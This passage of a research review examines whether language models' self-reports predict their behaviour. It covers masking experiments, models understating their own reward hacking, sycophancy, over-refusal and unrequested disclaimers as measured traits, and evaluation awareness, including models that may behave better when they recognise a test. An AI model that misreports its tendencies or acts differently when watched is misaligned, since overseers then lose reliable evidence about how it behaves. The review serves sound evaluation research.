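Blandfort and Pawar also did the reverse of masking. They added a description of how the test worked to the basic self-report question, without showing any test items. This should help a model that didn't know exactly which behaviour counted.

The description helped only on factual knowledge, where no answer would be an admission of misconduct. On PropensityBench, five of the six small models still answered exactly 0% to everything after reading how the pressure would escalate. On reward hacking, models that had given varied answers to the vague question predicted much lower rates once they were told that it meant choosing a wrong answer for points. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's average predicted rate fell from 75% to 0%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash's from 44% to 8%. Llama 4 Maverick gave only two different predictions, down from 14.

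This is some of the clearest evidence that explicit cues make self-reports more favourable. The description also clarified the question, so a model might have changed its answer because it had misunderstood the vague version. But better understanding should have brought the ranking closer to the measured behaviour, and the correlation on reward hacking fell by an average of 0.09 in the four models where the researchers could compare it.

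Including the exact test items, by contrast, raised the correlation on reward hacking to 0.28 in the same group of models, even though the accompanying text contained the same description. The specific examples evidently added information that the general description did not. Hiding the description might therefore make a model admit to more without making it more accurate about when it would misbehave.

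### A questionnaire about things chatbots do

Another possible explanation for the gap is that human questionnaires ask about kindness and sociability, which may be the wrong categories for a chatbot. Contreras wrote 300 items about behaviours that vary between models, such as refusing harmless requests, agreeing too readily and adding unrequested disclaimers, and avoided describing inner states. Twenty-five models from 17 developers answered each item 30 times in separate conversations.

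A factor analysis reduced 240 of the items to 100 and grouped them into five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire passed the usual reliability tests. The groups held up when Contreras split the data in half and when he left out each developer's models in turn, and a model's scores barely changed between runs.

To measure behaviour, Contreras gave each of the 25 models 20 ordinary user prompts, five times each, which produced 2,500 replies. Three language models rated all the replies, and 151 people rated a sample of 300. The people and the language models agreed moderately well about how the 25 models behaved, with an average correlation of 0.51. The correlation between self-reports and human ratings averaged 0.09, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.18.

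| Trait | Self-report and human ratings | Human and model ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |

The failure to predict guardedness is the most telling, because people rated that trait most reliably. Llama 4 Maverick described itself as slightly less guarded than the average model, but people rated it almost two standard deviations more guarded. Unreliable ratings are unlikely to explain that result, and so is a vocabulary unsuited to chatbots, since the questionnaire's vocabulary came from chatbots.

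Contreras suggests that models describe themselves as suitably careful however they behave, because training places more value on caution than on long answers. Verbosity, where neither a high nor a low rating earns as much approval, did have the highest correlation between self-reports and behaviour, but its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.70. Boldness, which isn't obviously more flattering than verbosity, had a correlation of only 0.10. The evidence that neutral questions predict behaviour is therefore weak, since it rests on one fairly neutral trait with an uncertain correlation.

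A flattering shift shared by all 25 models can't explain the low correlations either, because it would leave the models' order unchanged. The shift would have to vary between models, or the models would have to lack self-knowledge about how they differ from one another. Contreras did not ask them about AI models in general or try to make unflattering admissions easier, so his results don't show whether the models withhold self-knowledge or lack it. The results do weaken the explanation that human traits simply don't fit chatbots.

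Self-reported responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with language models' ratings and at 0.18 with human ratings. The difference was barely significant ($p = .042$) in a single uncorrected test. If it replicates, a researcher who checked self-reports only against an AI judge could mistake an idea of a responsive assistant that the model and the judge share for evidence about behaviour.

### Specific intentions in the same conversation

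Earlier studies using human questionnaires had also found gaps between models' self-reports and their behaviour. *The Personality Illusion* (2025) reports that models' self-reported traits did not reliably predict their behaviour. Giving a model a persona changed its self-reports as intended but had little or inconsistent effect on what it did.

Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), some of whom also wrote *The Personality Illusion*, asked in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* whether the choice of questionnaire explained the weak link between models' self-reports and their behaviour. They point out that even in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about 0.20. They compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour, in which people's attitudes, perceived social pressure and sense of control shape their intention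 to do something specific. In people, such intentions correlate with behaviour at about 0.47.

A Big Five item might be about whether the respondent is a cautious person, while the corresponding intention item is about turning over cards carefully in a particular game. For each task, the 11 models, which included Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered questions about two opposing policies, such as relying on independent judgement and deferring when uncertain.

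The four tasks were a card game that measures risk-taking, a sycophancy test in which another person disagrees about a moral dilemma, a test of how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, and a text version of the implicit association test for stereotypes. The researchers correlated each model's endorsement of a policy with how closely its behaviour followed that policy. They repeated the test across 27 combinations of temperature, random seed and system prompt. The questionnaire and the task were only sometimes in the same conversation.

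| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 |

When self-reports and behaviour were measured in the same conversation, their average correlation was 0.40 for the first three tasks, or 0.25 with implicit bias included. The best Big Five traits reached correlations of only 0.06 to 0.07 on those three tasks, and only one of 88 correlations was both significant and in the expected direction. The Big Five scores were often internally consistent, so unreliable measurement doesn't explain the weak correlations. A mismatch between broad traits and specific tasks explains part of the gap between self-reports and behaviour in earlier studies.

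The sycophancy results show that a high correlation between self-reports and behaviour doesn't necessarily mean self-knowledge. After answering questions about independent judgement, the models almost never changed their answers in the same conversation. In a separate conversation, several changed their answers 75–100% of the time. Their self-reports were fairly stable between the two settings (a correlation of 0.59), but their behaviour was not (−0.02).

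When the questionnaire was in the same conversation as the behavioural test, the models could read their earlier answers and acted in line with them. Their answers were just as flattering when the two were in separate conversations, but they no longer predicted behaviour. Kocielnik and colleagues recommend separate conversations for questionnaires meant to predict what a deployed model will do.

The honesty result is the best evidence that self-reports sometimes predict behaviour, since most of its correlation remained after the separation. However, the paper's main table links honesty to attitude and risk-taking to perceived control, while its appendix reverses these pairings, which makes the choice of attitude for the headline figure look less settled. The researchers also call honesty a provisional case because its two policies aren't proper opposites.

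This design can produce a strong correlation even when behaviour never changes. Suppose a model strongly endorses unbiased judgement, rates quick intuition lower, and makes the same stereotyped choices every time. Those choices score low against the unbiased policy and high against the intuitive one, so the correlation is negative. Kocielnik and colleagues compare the negative result on implicit bias to what happens when people try to suppress a bias and the effort backfires. A simpler explanation would be that a model approves of fairness and makes stereotyped choices every time, which fits the near-perfect stability of behaviour on this task (0.98).

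The correlations behind these averages also varied widely between models. Over all four tasks in the same conversation, the correlation was 0.75 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and −0.53 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B kept a reliably positive correlation in separate conversations. Personas made the self-reports more stable but gave no other model such a correlation, and they lowered the honesty correlation from 0.53 to 0.38.

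These results don't directly contradict *Strangers to Themselves*. Kocielnik and colleagues asked whether a model's behaviour follows a policy it endorses, whereas Blandfort and Pawar asked whether a model can predict how often it will misbehave in one condition compared with another. The honesty correlation could also reflect an accurate picture of how assistants usually behave. Kocielnik and colleagues did not test this by asking about AI models in general or by scoring one model's answers against another's behaviour.

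*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung et al., 2025) examined tests of sexism, racism and morality, where the approved answers are especially obvious. Kocielnik and colleagues summarise its result as weak to negative ecological validity, meaning that test scores were weakly or negatively correlated with behaviour in realistic tasks. If models simply didn't know how they behave, the correlations would tend to be near zero. A negative correlation would need a more systematic cause, such as training that changes a model's stated views more than its behaviour, or a task that measures a different kind of bias.

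### When the behavioural test is the problem

A self-report's failure to predict a benchmark result is weak evidence against the self-report if the model's behaviour elsewhere doesn't predict that result either. Blandfort and Pawar wrote new scenarios from the same short descriptions and tested each model on them. A model's behaviour in these scenarios correlated with its behaviour on the original evaluations at only 0.14 on average. A description such as "the user pushes back" covers many situations, and a model may act differently in each.

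If this were the main problem, the self-reports should have matched the new scenarios better than they matched the original tests. They did for demographic bias (0.53 against 0.35), but they matched the original test better for reward hacking (0.18 against −0.02) and for the airline agent's policy violations (0.47 against −0.14). Showing the model the exact items gives a stronger answer to the objection, because it specifies which situation the question is about. Even then, the model's predictions captured less than a third of the maximum possible given measurement noise.

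That answer works best for the five evaluations with short exchanges. In the longer tasks, the model was given only the opening situation and had to predict the whole interaction. Poor predictions there could result as much from the difficulty of predicting a long interaction as from the model's lack of accurate information about its own tendencies.

Models may also recognise a behavioural test. Blandfort and Pawar do not control for this, and they note that the very low rates of misconduct in some frontier models could reflect detection of the test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its good results, like its flattering answers, may be a product of the setting. The two would then agree without showing how the model behaves in ordinary use.

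## How to design a masking test and read its result

When a model's score falls after an experimenter hides a cue, the missing cue is only one possible cause. The new wording may be harder to understand or easier to agree with, or the model may answer any rewording differently. A good masking test measures these effects separately, but no established protocol does this. The design below combines methods from separate experiments, and nobody seems to have published a test of the whole design on language models.

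### Choosing a cue and writing the items

The experimenter first decides which cue to hide, because each kind of cue needs its own rewriting and its own check.

| Cue | Original | Masked version | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement of a test | "You are completing a personality questionnaire." | "Please respond to the statement below." | Can the model still tell that this is a test? |
| Trait word | "I am talkative." | "I often add another point after answering a question." | Can the model still name the trait? |
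| Disapproving word | "I tend to be lazy." | "I tend to do less work than I could." | Do raters find the statement less undesirable? |

The masked version of the laziness item sounds less damning but is still clearly about conscientiousness. The example below hides approval and disapproval because this is the most direct way to study socially desirable responding.

Next, raters score a pool of items for desirability. Okada and colleagues' nine-point scale would work, but they warn that such ratings depend on culture and context, and that researchers should collect new ones for a new language or domain. If the model will answer as itself, the raters should also judge how desirable each statement is for an AI assistant. For example, people may be charmed by a friend who adds another point after answering a question but find the same habit tiresome in a chatbot.

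The writer uses the ratings to select value-laden items, rated near either end of the scale, and neutral items, rated near the middle. Both sets are then rewritten in the same way, for example by replacing a descriptive word with a short description of behaviour. The neutral set shows how much this kind of rewriting changes the answers when there is little approval or disapproval to hide.

Each item also needs a placebo rewrite, which changes the wording about as much as the masked version does but keeps the cue. For the laziness item, it could be "I tend to be lazy when there is work to do." Placebos are needed because irrelevant changes can affect a model's answers. *Faithful or Fabricated* (2026) had five language models judge pairs of texts with irrelevant labels added. Three moved towards the side favoured by the labels by 0.42 to 0.49, on a measure where 0 means no movement.

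The placebo should also match the masked version in length and concreteness. For Song and colleagues' rewritten laziness item about laundry, a good placebo would restore the trait word, as in "is lazy and puts off washing clothes until none are clean". Comparing the two would show the effect of the word "lazy" without also comparing a general statement with a narrow one.

A language model can draft the rewrites, preferably one that won't be taking the test. For a control condition in *The Quine Test* (2026), a model from outside the main experiment reworded other models' self-descriptions but kept every claim. The same writer should produce the masked and placebo versions so that they don't differ in style.

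*Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (2025) masked whole prompts in a similar way. A model wrote seven versions of each test prompt, which were meant to look like ordinary use and keep the original meaning. The researchers then chose the version that a classifier trained on a model's internal activations scored as least like a test. That version may also have lost the most content, so it is safer to discard the versions that changed the meaning before choosing the one that best hides the cue.

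To check the meaning, people who don't know which version they are reading can match each statement to a trait and say whether it describes the same behaviour as the original. Ideally, a separate group of people would also answer all three versions, because even mild edits changed how Wu and Yang's questionnaire measured people.

### Running the test

Each model can answer all three versions of every item, because nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. People would notice that they had already answered nearly the same question. Each statement should have its own conversation unless the experiment tests the effect of seeing several together. If statements share a conversation, the experimenter should randomise their order and use the same set of orders for each version. Reversing the order of the answer options in half the runs offsets any preference for the first or last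 option.

The experimenter should repeat each question and write several masked and placebo versions of it. Repeating a question reduces the random variation in a model's answers to one wording, but it can't show whether another wording would produce a different answer.

### An invented example

Suppose a model answers on a five-point scale. The scorer reverses answers where necessary, so that 5 is always the most approved answer to a value-laden item. For neutral items, 5 means more of the trait. The average scores are:

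| Items | Original | Placebo | Masked | Cue effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden | 4.3 | 4.2 | 3.6 | 0.6 |
| Neutral | 3.2 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 0.1 |

The cue effect is the placebo score minus the masked score. The difference between the cue effects for the two sets is

$$(4.2 - 3.6) - (3.2 - 3.1) = 0.5$$

Comparing the masked value-laden items with the originals would give a larger drop of 0.7. Rewording accounts for 0.1 of that, because the score fell by that much in the placebo version, which kept the cue. Masking also lowered the neutral score by 0.1, although the answers to those items carried little social approval for it to hide. Subtracting both leaves a drop of 0.5 specific to value-laden items.

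The experimenter should decide in advance how large a placebo effect would be a problem. *Calibrating the Instrument* (2026) compared a placebo with a control condition in a survey of simulated people and treated average differences below 0.5 as negligible. That limit would be far too high here, because it is as large as the result.

### How lost meaning could produce the same numbers

We would expect a drop of 0.5 if approving and disapproving words had made the model's answers more flattering. But a model that no longer understands an item may choose the midpoint, which on value-laden items also looks like less socially desirable responding.

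Let $q$ be the proportion of masked items that the model answers with a 3 because it can't make sense of them. If its other answers stay the same on average, then

$$\text{masked score} = 3 + (1 - q)(\text{placebo score} - 3)$$

If $q$ is 0.5, the value-laden score falls from 4.2 to 3.6 and the neutral score from 3.2 to 3.1. These match the scores in the example, so lost meaning could explain the whole result without any change in socially desirable responding.

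The neutral items don't rule this out because they started at 3.2 and had almost no room to drift towards 3. A better neutral set would include statements that carry little social approval but still get a strong answer. For example, a chatbot might firmly agree that it usually writes in full sentences. If such items started at 4.2 and stayed there after masking, it would be less likely that the value-laden score dropped because the items lost meaning.

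The individual answers can also help show whether the model still understands the items. If half the answers change to 3 and the rest stay the same, the model has probably stopped understanding some items. If many 5s become 4s and few answers change to 3, a general loss of meaning is less likely.

### Testing the items on unflattering personas

Another way to test for lost meaning is to have the model answer as invented people with known, unflattering profiles, like some of the personas in Okada and colleagues' experiment.

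Suppose a persona is lazy, rude and disorganised and scores 1.8 on the placebo items. If half the masked items have lost their meaning, its score will rise to 2.4, closer to the midpoint. If masking has only removed flattery, its score should stay at 1.8 or fall, because any flattery would have raised it. The table shows how these explanations differ.

| Items and respondent | Placebo score | Masked score if only flattery was removed | Masked score if half the items lost their meaning |
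|---|---|---|---|
| Value-laden items, model as itself | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| Neutral items with strong answers, model as itself | 4.2 | about 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Value-laden items, unflattering persona | 1.8 | 1.8 or lower | 2.4 |

The researcher has to compare the actual scores, because a correlation with the personas' targets would not reveal uniform inflation or a uniform move towards the midpoint.

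Stable answers can also be inaccurate. *Simulating Eating Disorder Patients with LLMs* (2026) gave models descriptions of patients with published scores on an eating disorder questionnaire. For 30% of the combinations of item and condition, the models gave the same answer in all 50 runs. But they tended to overstate severity, with total scores higher than the patients' published scores.

The persona descriptions should describe conduct without repeating words from the items. If a description and a placebo item both contain the word "lazy", the model can answer the placebo item by matching words, but it has to interpret the masked item. The masked items would then recover the persona less well even if masking had preserved their meaning.

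If the masked items still recover the unflattering profiles, loss of meaning becomes a weaker explanation. It is still possible, because a model might understand that a lazy character does less work than she could but not know how to apply the statement to a chatbot.

Masking can also make a statement easier to agree with, as with Wu and Yang's reworded insult item. An unflattering persona won't reveal this problem, because it agrees with both versions. A persona described as hard-working but not tireless might reveal it, since it could deny being lazy but agree that it does less work than it is able to. If this persona's score also falls from 4.2 to 3.6, the masked statement is probably milder than the original, which may also explain the drop in the model's own score.

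Even if the items pass these tests, attributing the whole drop to desirability assumes that rewriting them didn't change the part of the answers that reflects the trait.

### Checking what the model recognised

If the masking was meant to hide the test or the trait, the experimenter has to check that the model recognised it less often than without masking. Asking the model before the questionnaire would reveal what the masking is meant to hide. Asking afterwards can't change the answers already given, but a model that says it was being tested may have worked this out only when asked.

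In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) studied this method by showing 12 models transcripts of tests and of ordinary use and asking which was which. They treat the result as an upper bound on unprompted recognition, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unasked. This assumes that the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has tested.

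To reduce the effect of prompting, Li and colleagues measured how well the answers separated the two kinds of transcript. They used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher "test" score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. If the question raises a model's suspicion of every transcript equally, the transcripts' ranking stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

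A masking test can use the same comparison by asking the recognition question about masked items, placebo items and ordinary requests. However, Li and colleagues note that the question may raise suspicion more for ambiguous transcripts than for clear ones. Masked items are ambiguous by design, so the question could make the masking look less successful than it was.

The choice of question also matters. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind certain coding and office tasks, it classified almost none of them as tests, but it classified more than 89% as tests when asked about their origin. Questions that worked well for one model sometimes worked poorly for another, so the experimenter should try several on each model. Some should be indirect, such as whether the person making the request seems to know what a good answer would look like.

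A model may recognise a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Different measures of evaluation awareness, a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use, can therefore give very different results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.5 identified evaluations 12.5% of the time when asked afterwards and Opus 4.6 did so 45.5% of the time. Spontaneous mentions of being evaluated fell from 11.0% for Opus 4.5 to 2.3% for Opus 4.6. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) reports that internal activations distinguished test prompts from ordinary ones in six open-weight models, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer, although at least 93.9% of each model's outputs showed no stated awareness. The activation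 measure barely correlated with stated awareness from prompt to prompt. But activations are not a reliable check either. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to print a section sign when it recognised an evaluation, without discussing the evaluation in its reasoning, then tried to predict the sign from earlier activations. The best result from each of three methods had a median AUROC of only 0.63 to 0.72 across four datasets, and all three methods were close to chance on one dataset.

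A model can also recognise a test or trait without using that knowledge in its answers. One way to check is to compare how much masking changes the score on different items. If the score falls most on the items where recognition also falls most, the loss of recognition is a plausible cause. If the score falls just as much on items the model still recognises, something else in the rewriting probably caused the drop.

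Another approach is to remove every run in which the model mentions being tested and see whether the effect remains. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) did this for a difference between cues in user messages and cues in tool outputs, and the difference shrank by no more than 0.002 in any model. The paper notes that selection effects and errors in flagging runs could still matter. The model may also have recognized the test without saying so in some of the remaining runs, so this check can't show that recognition played no part.

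### How much answers vary anyway

A difference of 0.5 means little if ordinary rewording often changes scores by that much. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (2026), measured this variation in a project called PERSIST. They gave 25 open models the BFI-44 and the Short Dark Triad in 250 random orders and tested 100 paraphrases of each item. They set the temperature to 0 for most experiments.

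Even in models with more than 400 billion parameters, answers to a typical item had a standard deviation above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Paraphrasing the items significantly increased the variation in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones. Item order affected the answers only when the conversation history was included. Including it made the large models more consistent and the small ones much less consistent.

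Repeating the same question can miss this kind of variation, because a model can give almost the same answer every time to one wording and reliably give a different answer to a paraphrase. *PTCBENCH* (2026) averaged five trials under neutral conditions and found very little difference between them.

The PERSIST figure is the spread of answers to one item, and the average of a whole scale varies less. Suppose each set in the masking test has $n$ items, with $w$ placebo wordings and $w$ masked wordings of each. If answers to different wordings vary independently with standard deviation $s$, and enough repeats have removed the other random variation, the standard error of the difference between the two cue effects is

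$$SE = \frac{2s}{\sqrt{nw}}$$

With ten items per set, one wording of each version and $s = 0.3$, the standard error is 0.19. The invented difference of 0.5 is then about 2.6 standard errors, which would be hard to attribute to chance. If $s$ is 0.8, the standard error is 0.51, and a difference of 0.5 could easily be chance. Writing five wordings of each version would reduce that standard error to 0.23. The number of repeats isn't in the formula, so asking the same questions more times wouldn't reduce the standard error.

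PERSIST's 0.3 is only a rough guide to $s$, because it includes variation from item order, which separate conversations would remove. The formula also assumes that the wordings share no flaw. If every masked version is vaguer than its placebo, adding more wordings will make the estimate more precise but won't remove the effect of the vagueness.

Switching to a questionnaire designed for chatbots may not reduce the variation in answers. When Tosato and colleagues adapted both questionnaires to language models, for example by changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", the answers varied about as much as before. Letting models reason before answering generally increased the variation, so researchers who change the reasoning setting and the wording together can't attribute the result to the wording.

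### What to report

Okada and colleagues recommend publishing questionnaire scores together with a measure of how easily social desirability distorts them. Li and colleagues similarly recommend reporting how recognisable a test is alongside its results. For a masking test, readers would need at least the following:

- The exact model version, settings and prompts, including whether the prompt mentioned a test and whether the model answered as itself or as a persona.
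- Every original, placebo and masked item, with its desirability ratings and an account of who rated it.
- The average score for every version of both item sets. Publishing only the final 0.5 would hide the placebo effect and the starting point of the neutral items.
- How often the model chose the midpoint on each version, and how well the masked items recovered the level of each persona.
- The recognition questions and the results for masked, placebo and ordinary text.
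- The number of wordings and repeats, the order of the items, and which comparisons the researchers had planned before seeing the answers.

The report should also count refusals and invalid answers separately for each version. In PERSIST, a single invalid answer disqualified the whole run. Under that rule, a model that refuses to rate "I tend to be lazy" but accepts the masked statement would have more placebo runs disqualified than masked ones. The cue effect would then be measured against only the placebo runs in which the model rated the laziness statement.
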